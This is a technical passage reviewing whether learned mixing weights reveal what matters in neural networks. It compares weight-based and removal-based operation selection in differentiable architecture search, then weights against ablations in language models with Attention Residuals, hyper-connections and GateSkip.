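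The clearest case was a search space with only two candidates per edge, a skip connection and a convolution. The skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of the 14 edges, but the convolution was stronger on seven of the 14. The weaker operation therefore had the larger weight on at least five edges, and possibly as many as nine. Choosing at random would pick the weaker operation on seven edges on average.

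Measuring strength this way is expensive. With seven candidates on each of 14 edges, and two types of cell to design, it would take 196 rounds of training to convergence. Wang and colleagues therefore select by removal instead:

```
while some edges still have several operations:
    pick one of those edges at random
    for each operation on that edge:
        remove it, measure validation accuracy, put it back
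    keep the operation whose removal gave the lowest accuracy
    delete the other operations on that edge
    train the remaining network for 5 epochs
```

A similar loop then removes whole edges to choose the two inputs of each node. Wang and colleagues applied the method to supernets from DARTS and two of its variants. SDARTS adds random noise to the mixing weights while the rest of the network trains, and SGAS finalizes one edge at a time during the search. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10, with the spread over repeated runs.

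| Supernet | Select by largest weight | Select by removal |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 3.00% ± 0.14 | 2.61% ± 0.08 |
| SDARTS | 2.67% ± 0.03 | 2.54% ± 0.10 |
| SGAS | 2.66% ± 0.24 | 2.56% ± 0.10 |

The DARTS result is well outside the spread, but the SGAS result isn't. However, the DARTS baseline is the faster version of the search. Compared with the slower version's 2.76%, the gain is 0.15 points instead of 0.39.

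Part of the gain comes from choosing the operation for one edge at a time, with training in between. As a control, Wang and colleagues kept that procedure but chose each operation by its weight, which gave 2.85%. On these figures, the gradual procedure accounts for 0.15 points of the improvement and the removal test for the other 0.24.

The differences were much larger in Zela and colleagues' four restricted search spaces, which include the one with noise as a candidate. The last column of this table comes from supernets whose mixing weights stayed equal throughout.

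| Candidates on each edge | Largest weight | Removal | Removal, weights never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, chosen in advance for each edge | 3.84% | 3.50% | 2.86% |
| Convolution, skip | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| Convolution, skip, zero | 3.34% | 2.49% | 2.52% |
| Convolution, noise | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |

In the last space, removal consistently selected the convolution on edges where noise had the larger weight. So the supernet contained the information needed to reject noise, but its mixing weights didn't reflect it.

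The last column casts doubt on using a learned weight to tell which operation matters. Removal did about as well or better without trained weights in all four spaces. In the full DARTS space it did worse without them (2.87% error against 2.61%), so training the weights may help there.

### Why skip connections get large weights

Skip connections often get the largest weight. Chu and colleagues ran DARTS on ImageNet with 19 layers to choose, and it picked a skip connection for 11 of them, which removes those layers. The resulting network classified 66.4% of images correctly. Their own method removed one layer, and its network classified 75.6% correctly.

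Wang and colleagues start from an idea about residual networks: successive layers all estimate the same ideal output, and each one refines the estimate a little. Call that ideal output m. On an edge with two candidates, the skip connection passes on the current estimate and the convolution computes another. Let $v_{\text{skip}}$ and $v_{\text{conv}}$ be the variances of their errors and c the covariance between the errors. If the convolution has weight a and the skip connection 1 − a, the variance of the mixture's error is

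$$a^2 v_{\text{conv}} + (1-a)^2 v_{\text{skip}} + 2a(1-a)c$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best weight for the convolution:

$$a_{\text{conv}} = \frac{v_{\text{skip}} - c}{v_{\text{conv}} + v_{\text{skip}} - 2c}$$

Each operation's weight depends on the other's error. If the skip connection's error variance is 1, the convolution's is 2 and the errors are uncorrelated, the convolution gets a weight of 1/3. With a covariance of 0.8, it gets 1/7. With a covariance above 1, the formula gives the convolution a negative weight. Softmax weights can't be negative, so training would push it towards zero.

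The main text of the paper has a looser version, in which each operation's raw softmax parameter is proportional to the other's error variance. That can't be right as written, because adding the same number to both parameters changes their ratio but not the weights. The appendix gives the exact formula, which includes the covariance and a logarithm, and then drops both. The simplification doesn't affect the main conclusion, since the operation with the smaller error variance gets the larger weight whatever the covariance is. Zhou and colleagues extend the loose version to three operations by using, for each one, the sum of the other two's variances. With independent errors, the exact weights are proportional to 1/v. For variances of 1, 2 and 4, these are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, whereas the sums would give 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, in the same order.

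An invented example shows how the larger weight can be correct for the supernet and still lead to a bad choice. Suppose m is the sum of ten independent signals, each with variance 1. Earlier convolutions have already computed eight of them, so the skip connection delivers those eight, and the convolution on this edge supplies the ninth. The skip connection lacks two signals, so its error variance is 2, and the convolution lacks nine, so its error variance is 9. Both lack the tenth signal, so the covariance of their errors is 1. The convolution's best weight is therefore 1/9.

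On this edge alone, the skip connection is the better estimate, but its accuracy depends on computation done on other edges, which the rule doesn't take into account. If every edge keeps its skip connection for the same reason, no convolutions are left to compute the eight signals.

Wang and colleagues support the refinement idea by swapping parts of trained networks at test time: two layers in each stage of VGG (a network without skip connections) and of a residual network, and two edges in every cell of a DARTS supernet.

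| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 92.7% | 9.8% |
| Residual network | 93.9% | 83.2% |
| DARTS supernet | 88.4% | 81.1% |

The supernet behaves much more like the residual network than like VGG, which fits the idea that its edges all estimate the same thing. Some of its robustness to swapping edges may have a simpler explanation, though. Skip connections and pooling are identical on every edge, so a swap leaves much of each mixture unchanged.

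They also found that the gap between the skip connection's weight and the convolution's grew as the supernet's accuracy improved, as their account predicts. But both quantities rise during training, so this is weaker evidence for their account than it looks.

This account can't explain why DARTS prefers noise. Suppose that noise, the convolution's output and m all have variance 1, and that the convolution's output has a correlation ρ with m. The formula then gives noise a weight of (1 − ρ)/2, which is below one half whenever ρ is positive, so even a poor convolution should get more weight than noise.

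### Other explanations and their remedies

Skip connections may also win because they make the supernet learn faster. In *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020), Zhou and colleagues relate the convergence rate to the weights of the different operations. *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), a survey, summarizes the result as faster supernet convergence with more skip connections. Gradient descent then raises the weights of skip connections because that lowers the validation loss soonest. Zhou and colleagues add that convolutions are at a disadvantage early on, when they have barely trained.

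If skip connections dominated only because the convolutions were untrained, training the convolutions before the mixing weights start to move should prevent it. Zhou and colleagues ran a version of this test with 15 epochs of warm-up, and skip connections still dominated in ordinary DARTS. But they had also started the skip connection at a higher weight than the other operations (0.216 against 0.196 for each), so the test doesn't separate the two causes.

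Their remedy is a penalty that adds the average of all the raw softmax parameters to the loss. With this penalty, a 3 × 3 convolution, the best choice for that edge, overtook the skip connection in the same test. The penalty pushes every parameter down by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax's output, so under plain gradient descent the weights would move exactly as before. It probably works because Adam rescales gradients. Once the penalty makes up most of each gradient, the differences between operations move the weights more slowly. If so, changing how the optimiser scales its steps was enough to change which operation had the largest weight.

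*Progressive DARTS* (2019) uses dropout to discourage skip connections and also fixes how many the final cell may keep. Three searches with identical settings had kept between two and four of them in the main type of cell. This limit overrides the weights on how many skip connections to keep, but the weights still determine which ones.

Chu and colleagues blame softmax competition between operations. They give each operation its own sigmoid weight and keep operations whose weight passes a threshold, with at most two edges per node. Over seven searches, the final networks had an average error of 2.54%. An extra loss term pushes each sigmoid weight away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1, so that removing the low-weight operations at the end changes the network less. The term also makes the finished weights look more decisive than the evidence supports, because it pushes a weight of 0.6 upwards whether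 or not the operation is useful.

Zela and colleagues point instead to the curvature of the validation loss. Over 24 architectures from one search space, the largest curvature with respect to the mixing weights correlated at 0.867 with the final network's test error. In a space small enough to train all 81 possible cells, DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it around epoch 40, with no sign of this in the supernet's validation error. They interpret this as the mixing weights overfitting the images used to train them, which could also explain how the search selects noise. Stopping the search when the curvature rose sharply cut the test error from 4.42% to 3.41% in the space with convolutions and skip connections.

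Chen and Hsieh (2020), in *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization*, explain why curvature should matter. Deleting all but one operation moves the vector of mixing weights by a large step Δ. Under the curvature estimate for an ablation, this raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta$, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In one DARTS supernet, small changes to the mixing weights lowered validation accuracy from over 90% to less than 10%. Their remedy, SDARTS, adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to each mixing weight during training. On average this adds ε²/6 times the sum of the diagonal entries of H to the training loss, so the network learns to tolerate changes in the mixing weights.

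However, curvature isn't a reliable warning sign. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) reports searches in which curvature kept growing, yet the selected networks matched or beat those from regularised methods. Wang and colleagues got good networks out of DARTS supernets without changing how those supernets trained, which is also evidence against curvature being the full explanation.

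### How reliable is selection by removal?

When each edge has two candidate operations, removing one is the same as keeping only the other, apart from a possible change of scale. With more candidates, the two tests are no longer equivalent, and either can pick an operation other than the one that will do best in a new network trained from scratch, which is the one the search is meant to find.

Xiang, Dudziak and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Cost Operation Scoring in Differentiable Architecture Search*, compared the tests with that goal. They used NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark that has five candidate operations on each of six edges and records the accuracy of all 15,625 resulting networks. They ranked the operations on each edge by the accuracy of the best network that uses each one there, then checked how well various scores reproduced that ranking.

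The DARTS weights correlated weakly and negatively with it. The removal effect had a correlation of about 0.4 at the start, rising to 0.6 as the program settled the edges one at a time with training in between. Removal is therefore a better guide than the weights, but not a precise one. When Xiang and colleagues chose all six operations from the first round of removal scores, the resulting network ranked 13,770th and had an error of 19.4%, compared with 5.6% for the best network. Choosing by weight gave the network ranked 15,231st, with an error of 45.7%.

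Wang and colleagues' measure of strength, the accuracy after keeping one operation and continuing training, also did badly. It correlated negatively with the accuracy of the best final network. Xiang and colleagues trained for only five epochs in that comparison, not to convergence. But in a separate experiment with longer training, the supernet ended up about equally accurate whichever operation they kept on an edge. If the same holds in the space with convolutions and skip connections, some of the disagreements between weight and strength on its 14 edges could be noise. The fall in test error from 4.85% to 2.79% in that space doesn't depend on the measure, so it is better evidence that choosing operations by weight worked badly.

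Removal can favour skip connections for the same reason that the weights do. In the example with ten signals, the edge loses eight if the skip connection is removed and one if the convolution is removed. Xiang and colleagues give essentially this explanation for why removal selected skip connections on their benchmark. Neither the weights nor removal shows where the eight signals came from. *Shapley-NAS* (2022) tries to account for an operation's dependence on other operations by averaging its effect over many combinations of them, which takes far more evaluations.

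The benchmark also shows how much the supernet matters. The table gives the average test errors of networks chosen by a search on CIFAR-10, both on that dataset and on two harder ones.

| Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 13.4% | 39.2% | 66.9% |
| Removal, trained mixing weights | 11.9% | 45.7% | 69.6% |
| Removal, equal mixing weights | 6.2% | 34.0% | 61.4% |

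With trained mixing weights, selection by removal was hardly better than picking a network at random, and worse on two of the three datasets. It was clearly better with equal weights. One possible reason is that an operation with a small weight also gets small gradients, so in a supernet dominated by skip connections, the convolutions never become good enough for their removal to matter. In that case, removing them would correctly show that the supernet doesn't need them, even though a network trained from scratch would need them.

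Some methods score operations without training the supernet. Xiang and colleagues removed operations from an untrained supernet and measured the change in training-free scores. These changes had correlations of up to 0.77 with the best final accuracy. Zhang, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Connection Sensitivity Matters for Training-free DARTS*, argue that removal with such scores favours operations with many parameters. The cells that Xiang and colleagues found in the DARTS space do have more parameters than Wang and colleagues' cells (4.7 million on average, compared with 3.0 million), at almost the same error (2.64% and 2.61%). Zhang and colleagues instead score each connection's sensitivity at initialisation, which takes under nine seconds in the DARTS space. Scores computed before training can help to choose an architecture, but they can't show which pathways a trained network relies on.

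## Learned routing across depth in language models, compared with interventions

Architecture search discards its mixing weights once it has chosen a network, but two recent language model designs, Attention Residuals and hyper-connections, keep theirs. Both replace the fixed residual connection with trained weights, so the finished model computes hundreds or thousands of mixing weights for every token. These weights seem to show which earlier results each layer uses.

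### A softmax over earlier layers

With Attention Residuals, a layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs instead of their sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula. If $v_0$ is the embedding and $v_i$ the output of layer i, layer l receives

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp(q_l\cdot\text{RMSNorm}(v_i))}{\sum_j \exp(q_l\cdot\text{RMSNorm}(v_j))}$$

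Each layer has its own trained query $q_l$, which is the same for every input. The mixing weights still differ from token to token because the outputs $v_i$ do.

In *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), the queries start at zero, so every source has the same weight. Each layer then receives the ordinary residual stream divided by the number of sources. Because the layer normalises its input, the network initially computes the same thing as an ordinary transformer. Equal weights are therefore a natural neutral point for this design.

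The RMSNorm inside the score stops a source from getting a large weight just because its vector is long, although the norm's trained factors can restore some of the length differences, as *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) points out. But the vectors in the sum keep their original lengths, so a large weight doesn't necessarily mean a large contribution.

Mixing over every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so large models use a block version. It adds up the outputs within each block, then mixes the embedding, the sums of the finished blocks and the partial sum of the current block. In the AliceAI model, a block covers eight sublayers, so you can't tell from a large weight on a block which of the eight outputs the layer needs. *Attention Residuals* tests the design in a model with 48 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and reports better results on all its downstream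 tasks.

### Removing sources from a trained model

Javadov compared these weights with ablations in a block version with 28 layers and 0.6 billion parameters. Each of 200 prompts paired two to four first names with words, then asked for the word paired with one of the names. The model scored four candidate answers. Javadov masked one kind of source at a time, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell.

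The table shows the average mass and how much removal degrades performance, separately for attention and feed-forward sublayers. The neutral mass is what each kind of source would get if all the weights were equal, calculated here from the number of sources in each layer.

| Source | Neutral mass | Attention: mass | Attention: cost | Feed-forward: mass | Feed-forward: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
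| Embedding | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Previous block | 0.174 | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.335 | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current state | 0.245 | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward sublayers, the current state has more than two and a half times the mass of the embedding, but removing the embedding increases the loss five times as much. That increase, 6.38 nats, means the probability of the right answer falls by a factor of about 590, compared with a factor of 3.5 for removing the current state. Removing the embedding from all sublayers at once cut accuracy from 54.0% to 23.5%, about chance level. In attention, the older blocks have the largest mass, but removing the current state hurts performance more.

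Javadov concludes that average mass is a misleading indicator of causal importance. That is right about the source with the largest mass, which wasn't the most important one in either kind of sublayer. The rest of the ranking looks better, though. In both cases the top two sources swap places and the bottom two are in the right order, a rank correlation of 0.8. (Two unrelated rankings of four items agree at least that well one time in six, so this isn't good evidence for the weights either.)

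Averaging over depth could also have produced the mismatch. The masses are averages over all 28 layers, but when Javadov repeated the ablations separately for the early, middle and late layers, all the harm from removing the embedding came from the first nine. If the feed-forward sublayers gave the embedding a weight of 0.6 in those nine layers and 0.05 in the other nineteen, the average would be 0.227, almost exactly the value in the table, even though the weights were largest where the embedding mattered. Masses for each layer would show whether this happened.

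A similar problem is that the masses come from the last token of prompts the model answered correctly, while the effects of masking were measured on all 200 prompts, apparently with masking at every token. The model may use the embedding mostly at earlier tokens, where the names and words are.

Removing the previous block changes individual answers, but the effects average out, so overall performance barely changes. When Javadov removed it from all sublayers, 18 of the 200 answers changed, with a net gain of one correct answer. The same removal changed only one answer in the control model described below. With about 9% of the mass, the previous block looks like the clearest case of mass without importance, but "no detectable causal role" is too strong.

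### A control with weights set by a schedule

The control is an ordinary transformer of the same size, which Javadov loaded into the code for Attention Residuals. Its queries are zero, and a fixed bias gives the current state about twenty times the weight of any other source, so the weights can't reflect any learned routing. The current state gets an average mass of 0.840, exactly the value given by the formula.

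That mass is the same in attention and feed-forward sublayers, but the damage from removing the current state is 2.64 in attention and 8.82 in the feed-forward sublayers. The weights can't explain this difference, so the two kinds of sublayer must differ in how sensitive they are to a changed input. Comparing a weight in attention with one in a feed-forward sublayer is therefore risky, even when both use the same softmax over the same sources.

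Removing every source except the current state made the control only 0.015 worse. An ordinary transformer could hardly work on the output of its last few sublayers alone, so in this code the current state must hold the whole residual stream so far. If the trained model works the same way, its current state already contains the previous block, which would explain why removing that block does so little harm.

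Javadov lists several limits on the results. The task is synthetic, neither model is very good at it, and there is only one checkpoint of each kind. Without intermediate cases, such as an ordinary transformer that starts to learn routing halfway through training, the comparison can't show whether the trained model's pattern depends on training from scratch. Javadov also leaves open when the pattern emerges during training.

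### Reading, writing and mixing four streams

Hyper-connections keep several residual streams instead of averaging over stored outputs. If the rows of X are the streams, each sublayer F updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = H X_l + w^\top F(r X_l)$$

Here r stands for the reading weights, w for the writing weights and H for the matrix that mixes the streams. In the constrained form, mHC, every row and column of H sums to 1.

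Because of this constraint, H affects only the differences between streams. The streams usually start as identical copies, in which case the first mixer has no effect, even if its weights look striking in a plot.

Zhao and colleagues examined the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The streams are identical at the first attention sublayer. From layer 1 onward, they point in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40, so the later mixers combine distinct inputs.

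The mixers deviate from the identity by an average of 0.046 in layers 0 to 21 and 0.009 in layers 22 to 42. If the mixing is spread evenly, each stream keeps about 91% of its own content at an early sublayer and 98% at a late one. Judged by these figures alone, the late mixers seem to hardly matter, and the early ones might not seem to matter much either.

The table shows the results when Zhao and colleagues changed the mixers and when they kept only the largest reading or writing weights for each token. They always rescaled the remaining weights to keep the sum the same.

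| Change to the trained model | Rise in perplexity | Change in average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Late mixers set to the identity | 1.9% | +0.04 points |
| Early mixers set to the identity | 41.4% | not reported |
| All mixers set to the identity | 42.3% | −3.28 |
| Early mixers fixed at their averages | 0.2% | −0.25 |
| Three largest reading weights kept | 2.4% | −0.38 |
| Three largest writing weights kept | 2.7% | −0.05 |
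| Two largest reading weights kept | 12.1% | −2.92 |
| Two largest writing weights kept | 14.0% | −6.59 |

The reading of the late mixers held up well, but the size of the weights was a poor guide for the early ones, perhaps partly because small amounts of mixing add up. Suppose that every early mixer keeps 90.8% of each stream and takes 3.1% from each of the others. A difference between two streams then shrinks by a factor of 0.877 at each sublayer, leaving only 0.3% of it after 44 sublayers. The combined effect of the early mixers is therefore far from the identity, even though each one looks close to it. The streams still don't merge, because the sublayers keep writing new differences into them.

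The same calculation for the late mixers gives a factor of 0.976 per sublayer, which leaves 36% of a difference after 42 sublayers, too much to neglect. The weights didn't guarantee that the late mixers would be dispensable, so the ablation was worth doing even for the reading that turned out to be right.

Fixing each early mixer at its average over tokens barely changed perplexity, so a plot of one average matrix per sublayer would be a fair summary here. Zhao and colleagues computed the averages on the same kind of web text that they used to measure perplexity, but scores on the benchmarks, which are quite different from that text, barely changed either.

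### An effective number of two, but not two streams

The reading and writing weights are concentrated, with the effective number of streams averaging 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. Even so, keeping only two streams per token raised perplexity by 12–14%, while keeping three was nearly harmless.

When the effective number is close to two, the other two weights can still be well above zero. If a sublayer's writing shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number is 2.4, which is typical of the late feed-forward sublayers. Keeping only the two largest then redirects a fifth of what the sublayer writes. The average is 1.8 partly because early attention sublayers have an effective number of only 1.3. Since Zhao and colleagues pruned all 86 sublayers at once, it is unclear how much of the damage came from the late ones.

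The largest stream also changes with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominate most of the reading in the first half of the network, and streams 2 and 3 in the second half. In 38% of the sublayers, the stream with the largest reading weight isn't the one with the largest writing weight. Every stream is the weakest somewhere, so the model may not be able to drop one stream altogether, even though keeping three weights per token works.

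Ranking pathways by importance would give a different order on web text than on mathematics. Setting all the mixers to the identity raised perplexity on web text three times as much as keeping two writing weights did, but lowered the benchmark average only half as much. Nearly all of this reversal comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the other five benchmarks, the average fell by 3.0 points with the mixers set to the identity and by 0.4 points with two writing weights.

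### One dominant stream in small models

Alimaskina and colleagues studied much smaller models, with 120 and 360 million parameters. Most of their results come from mHC-lite, which builds each mixer as a weighted average of the 24 possible reorderings of four streams. This makes the mixer's rows and columns sum to exactly 1 without repeated rescaling.

In the 120-million-parameter model, one stream soon came to dominate both reading and writing and stayed dominant through most of the network. Its vectors also grew much longer than those of the other streams. As a further check, Alimaskina and colleagues trained a crosscoder, which describes all four streams with one shared set of features and shows which stream each feature is strongest in. From layer 4 on, most features were strongest in the dominant stream.

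So lengths and features agree with the weights. None of this is an ablation, though, and Alimaskina and colleagues didn't test how the model performs without the dominant stream or without the weak ones. (Peng and colleagues did remove streams, in a different model.)

To test the mixers, which were close to the identity after the first layers, Alimaskina and colleagues retrained the models with most mixers frozen at the identity and only every sixth layer's mixer free to learn. They also tried a small change to the initialisation, in which a trained vector scales each stream's copy of the embedding coordinate by coordinate, starting from slightly different values near 1. The table gives perplexity on held-out text from the training dataset.

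| Model | Standard start | Standard start, most mixers frozen | Changed start | Changed start, most mixers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mHC, 120M | 26.44 | 26.72 | 26.08 | 25.74 |
| mHC, 360M | 24.61 | 24.45 | 22.78 | 24.35 |
| mHC-lite, 120M | 26.22 | 25.93 | 25.65 | 25.88 |
| mHC-lite, 360M | 24.51 | 24.54 | 24.29 | 24.36 |

With the standard initialization, freezing most mixers changed perplexity by about 1% at most, and it helped as often as it hurt. The reading of the weights was right again. Because the models were retrained with the mixers frozen, the result supports a stronger claim than an ablation would, namely that these models could learn about equally well without most of their mixers.

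Results on C4, a different collection of web text, were much less consistent. Freezing the mixers raised perplexity from 50.95 to 55.15 in the larger mHC-lite model but lowered it from 55.39 to 51.38 in the larger mHC model. There are no repeated runs on C4, so these changes might be ordinary variation between runs. If they are real, the claim that freezing is harmless holds only for text like the training data.

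Changing the start lowered perplexity in all four models and made the streams' lengths more even. This suggests that one stream dominated partly because of the identical start.

Alimaskina and colleagues also say that freezing the mixers tends to hurt performance more after the changed start, and that mixing therefore matters more once the streams differ. The evidence is thin. One of the four differences is large (22.78 against 24.35 in the larger mHC model), two are small, and one is in the opposite direction. Even the large one almost disappears on WikiText-103, where the same two networks scored 45.73 and 45.87.

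### Comparing the small models with the large one

In both the small models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the later mixers are close to the identity, and replacing them does little harm. But the small models depend on one stream nearly throughout, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash switches between streams. The models differ in size, amount of training, data and architecture, so we can't tell which of these explains the contrast. The number of streams probably isn't the whole explanation, since Alimaskina and colleagues found uneven use with two, four, eight and sixteen streams.

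The results for early mixing come from different tests, so they may not conflict. Zhao and colleagues set the early mixers to the identity in a finished large model, whose other parameters had adapted to the mixing, and this ruined perplexity. Alimaskina and colleagues let small models adapt to the absence of mixing, and these could do without most of their early mixers. A large model trained without mixing might also do well. Zhao and colleagues mention that Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams with the mixers fixed at the identity, but they don't compare it with an otherwise identical model that has trained mixers.

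Training length may also matter. Alimaskina and colleagues trained the 120-million-parameter model on 1.3, 2.6 and 5.2 billion tokens and found that mixing between streams increased slowly with the number of tokens. They compared only the end points of three runs, but the results suggest that a mixer may be near the identity after a short run because it hasn't had time to move. Zhao and colleagues had only the finished checkpoint for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Published matrices from a few dozen intermediate checkpoints would show whether its late mixers ever moved away from the identity and came back.

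In *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) added four streams to OLMo-2-1B, an already trained language model, and trained only the new weights. In one version, every entry of every mixer started at about 0.25, so the streams were completely mixed. After training, the mixers in some later sublayers were close to the identity, while others still mixed the streams. A mixer that moves from complete mixing to near the identity is better evidence that training favors separate streams than one that starts near the identity and stays there.

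They then fixed all the mixers at the identity during training, which lowered the test loss with any number of streams, from 1.37 to 1.36 with two and from 1.32 to 1.27 with sixteen. However, they had read the learned weights in a different version of the design. In the version they tested, the mixers already started at the identity, so the result doesn't show that fixing them would help in the version where they had to move there during training. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that mixing disturbs what the original model has already learned, which would make this result specific to fine-tuning.

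### Skipping tokens where gates are low

Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, went beyond reading gates and used them to decide which computations to leave out. Their method, GateSkip, adds a gate to every attention and feed-forward sublayer of a finished language model:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)\odot\sigma(W h_l + b)$$

⊙ means that each coordinate of the output has its own gate. The biases start at 5, so the gates start at about 0.993 and the model at first behaves almost as before. Training continues with a penalty that pulls the gates towards zero. In each layer, the method ranks the tokens by their average gate, and the lowest-ranked tokens skip the layer and pass through unchanged. The share of tokens that the model processes falls from 100% to 80% during training so that the model can adapt to skipping.

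On two tasks that require written answers, a Llama model of about one billion parameters trained with GateSkip averaged 23.5% accuracy without skipping and 22.1% when skipping saved 15% of the computation. The gates therefore picked out tokens that the trained network could skip with little loss of accuracy. But the penalty and the gates had already lowered accuracy, since the model without gates scored 31.0% after the same kind of fine-tuning. At 15% savings, GateSkip keeps 94% of the gated model's accuracy without skipping, but only 71% of the accuracy of the model without gates.

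Skipping random tokens in the ordinary model reduced accuracy to 1.7%. This comparison may overstate the benefit of the gates, because GateSkip was also trained with skipped tokens. Skipping random tokens in the gated model would be a fairer control.

Scale symmetry matters here too, because a network whose weights can all train can satisfy the penalty by halving a gate and doubling the sublayer's output. Laitenberger and colleagues prevented this by freezing the original model and training only the gates. Accuracy without any skipping was then 14.9%, compared with 26.8% for the usual method in the same experiments. When skipping saved 15% of the computation, both versions lost a similar fraction of their accuracy (15% and 13%), so the frozen model's gates ranked the tokens about as well as the usual method's. Adapting the rest of the network may have helped mainly by compensating for the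 smaller gates.

The choice of penalty made a bigger difference. Another version pushed each layer's average gate towards the share of tokens to be processed, which was never below 80%. It scored 36.0% without skipping, the best result in that set, but only 18.1% when it saved 5% of the computation. With the usual penalty, the same saving lowered the score by 1.3 points. If the other version's gates stayed near their target, even a token with a relatively low gate still received most of the sublayer's output, so skipping the sublayer for that token removed a large contribution.

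### What might separate the good readings from the bad

A first guess is that a source's distance from its neutral value is informative, while its rank among competing sources isn't. Javadov's results allow a rough test. In attention, dividing each source's mass by its neutral value gives 1.38 for the current state, 1.10 for the older blocks, 0.80 for the embedding and 0.57 for the previous block. Ranking the sources by how much ablating them harms performance gives the same order. The raw masses wrongly put the older blocks first, largely because there are up to five of them.

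The correction fails in the feed-forward sublayers, where the current state has 2.5 times its neutral mass and the embedding has slightly less than its own, yet the embedding matters far more. It's also unclear which value is neutral, because Javadov doesn't give the trained model's initial bias. If it was the same as the control's, the embedding's mass in the feed-forward sublayers rose from 0.042 to 0.228, the largest relative increase there. Relative increases from that starting point correctly identify the most important source in the feed-forward sublayers but not in attention, so no single reference value works for both.

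A neutral softmax weight also differs from a neutral mixer, because a source with weight 1/n still contributes, while a mixer at the identity exchanges nothing between streams. Perhaps what matters is whether a weight is close to the value that switches its pathway off. The late mixers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash were close to that value, as were the smallest of the four reading and writing weights, most mixers in the small models, and probably the lowest gates in GateSkip. Ablating a pathway that is already nearly off changes little in the computation, so a small effect on performance is unsurprising. In Javadov's model, ablating the pathways with the three smallest masses (0.083, 0.085 and 0.099) also did the least harm on average for their kind of sublayer.

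On this view, a very low weight can be fair evidence that a trained network doesn't need a pathway, but the order of the large weights is poor evidence of which pathway it needs most. GateSkip's comparisons may also be more reliable because they are between values of the same gate on different tokens, and any rescaling of the sublayer's output affects all of them alike. Two pathways with separate outputs can be rescaled by different amounts, which would distort a comparison of their weights.

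This hypothesis was drawn after the fact from a few models that differ in many other ways, and two results already fit it poorly. The early mixers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash were only about 12% of the way from the identity to complete mixing, yet the model depended on them. In the smallest ConViT, removing position from layers whose gates looked almost closed still lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. Both interventions changed many sublayers at once, so small effects could have accumulated, but the hypothesis would then need a stricter definition of "close to off" when there are many weights.

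Javadov's trained model would be a good place to test this hypothesis. It has 56 sublayers and 280 sublayer-source pairs, so masking each pair separately would take 280 runs over the 200 prompts, which is little compute for a model of this size. If the hypothesis is right, masking nearly any pair below some low weight should have little effect, and above that threshold the weight should be a poor predictor of the effect. Repeating the test on a model trained from another seed would show whether the same threshold holds there.
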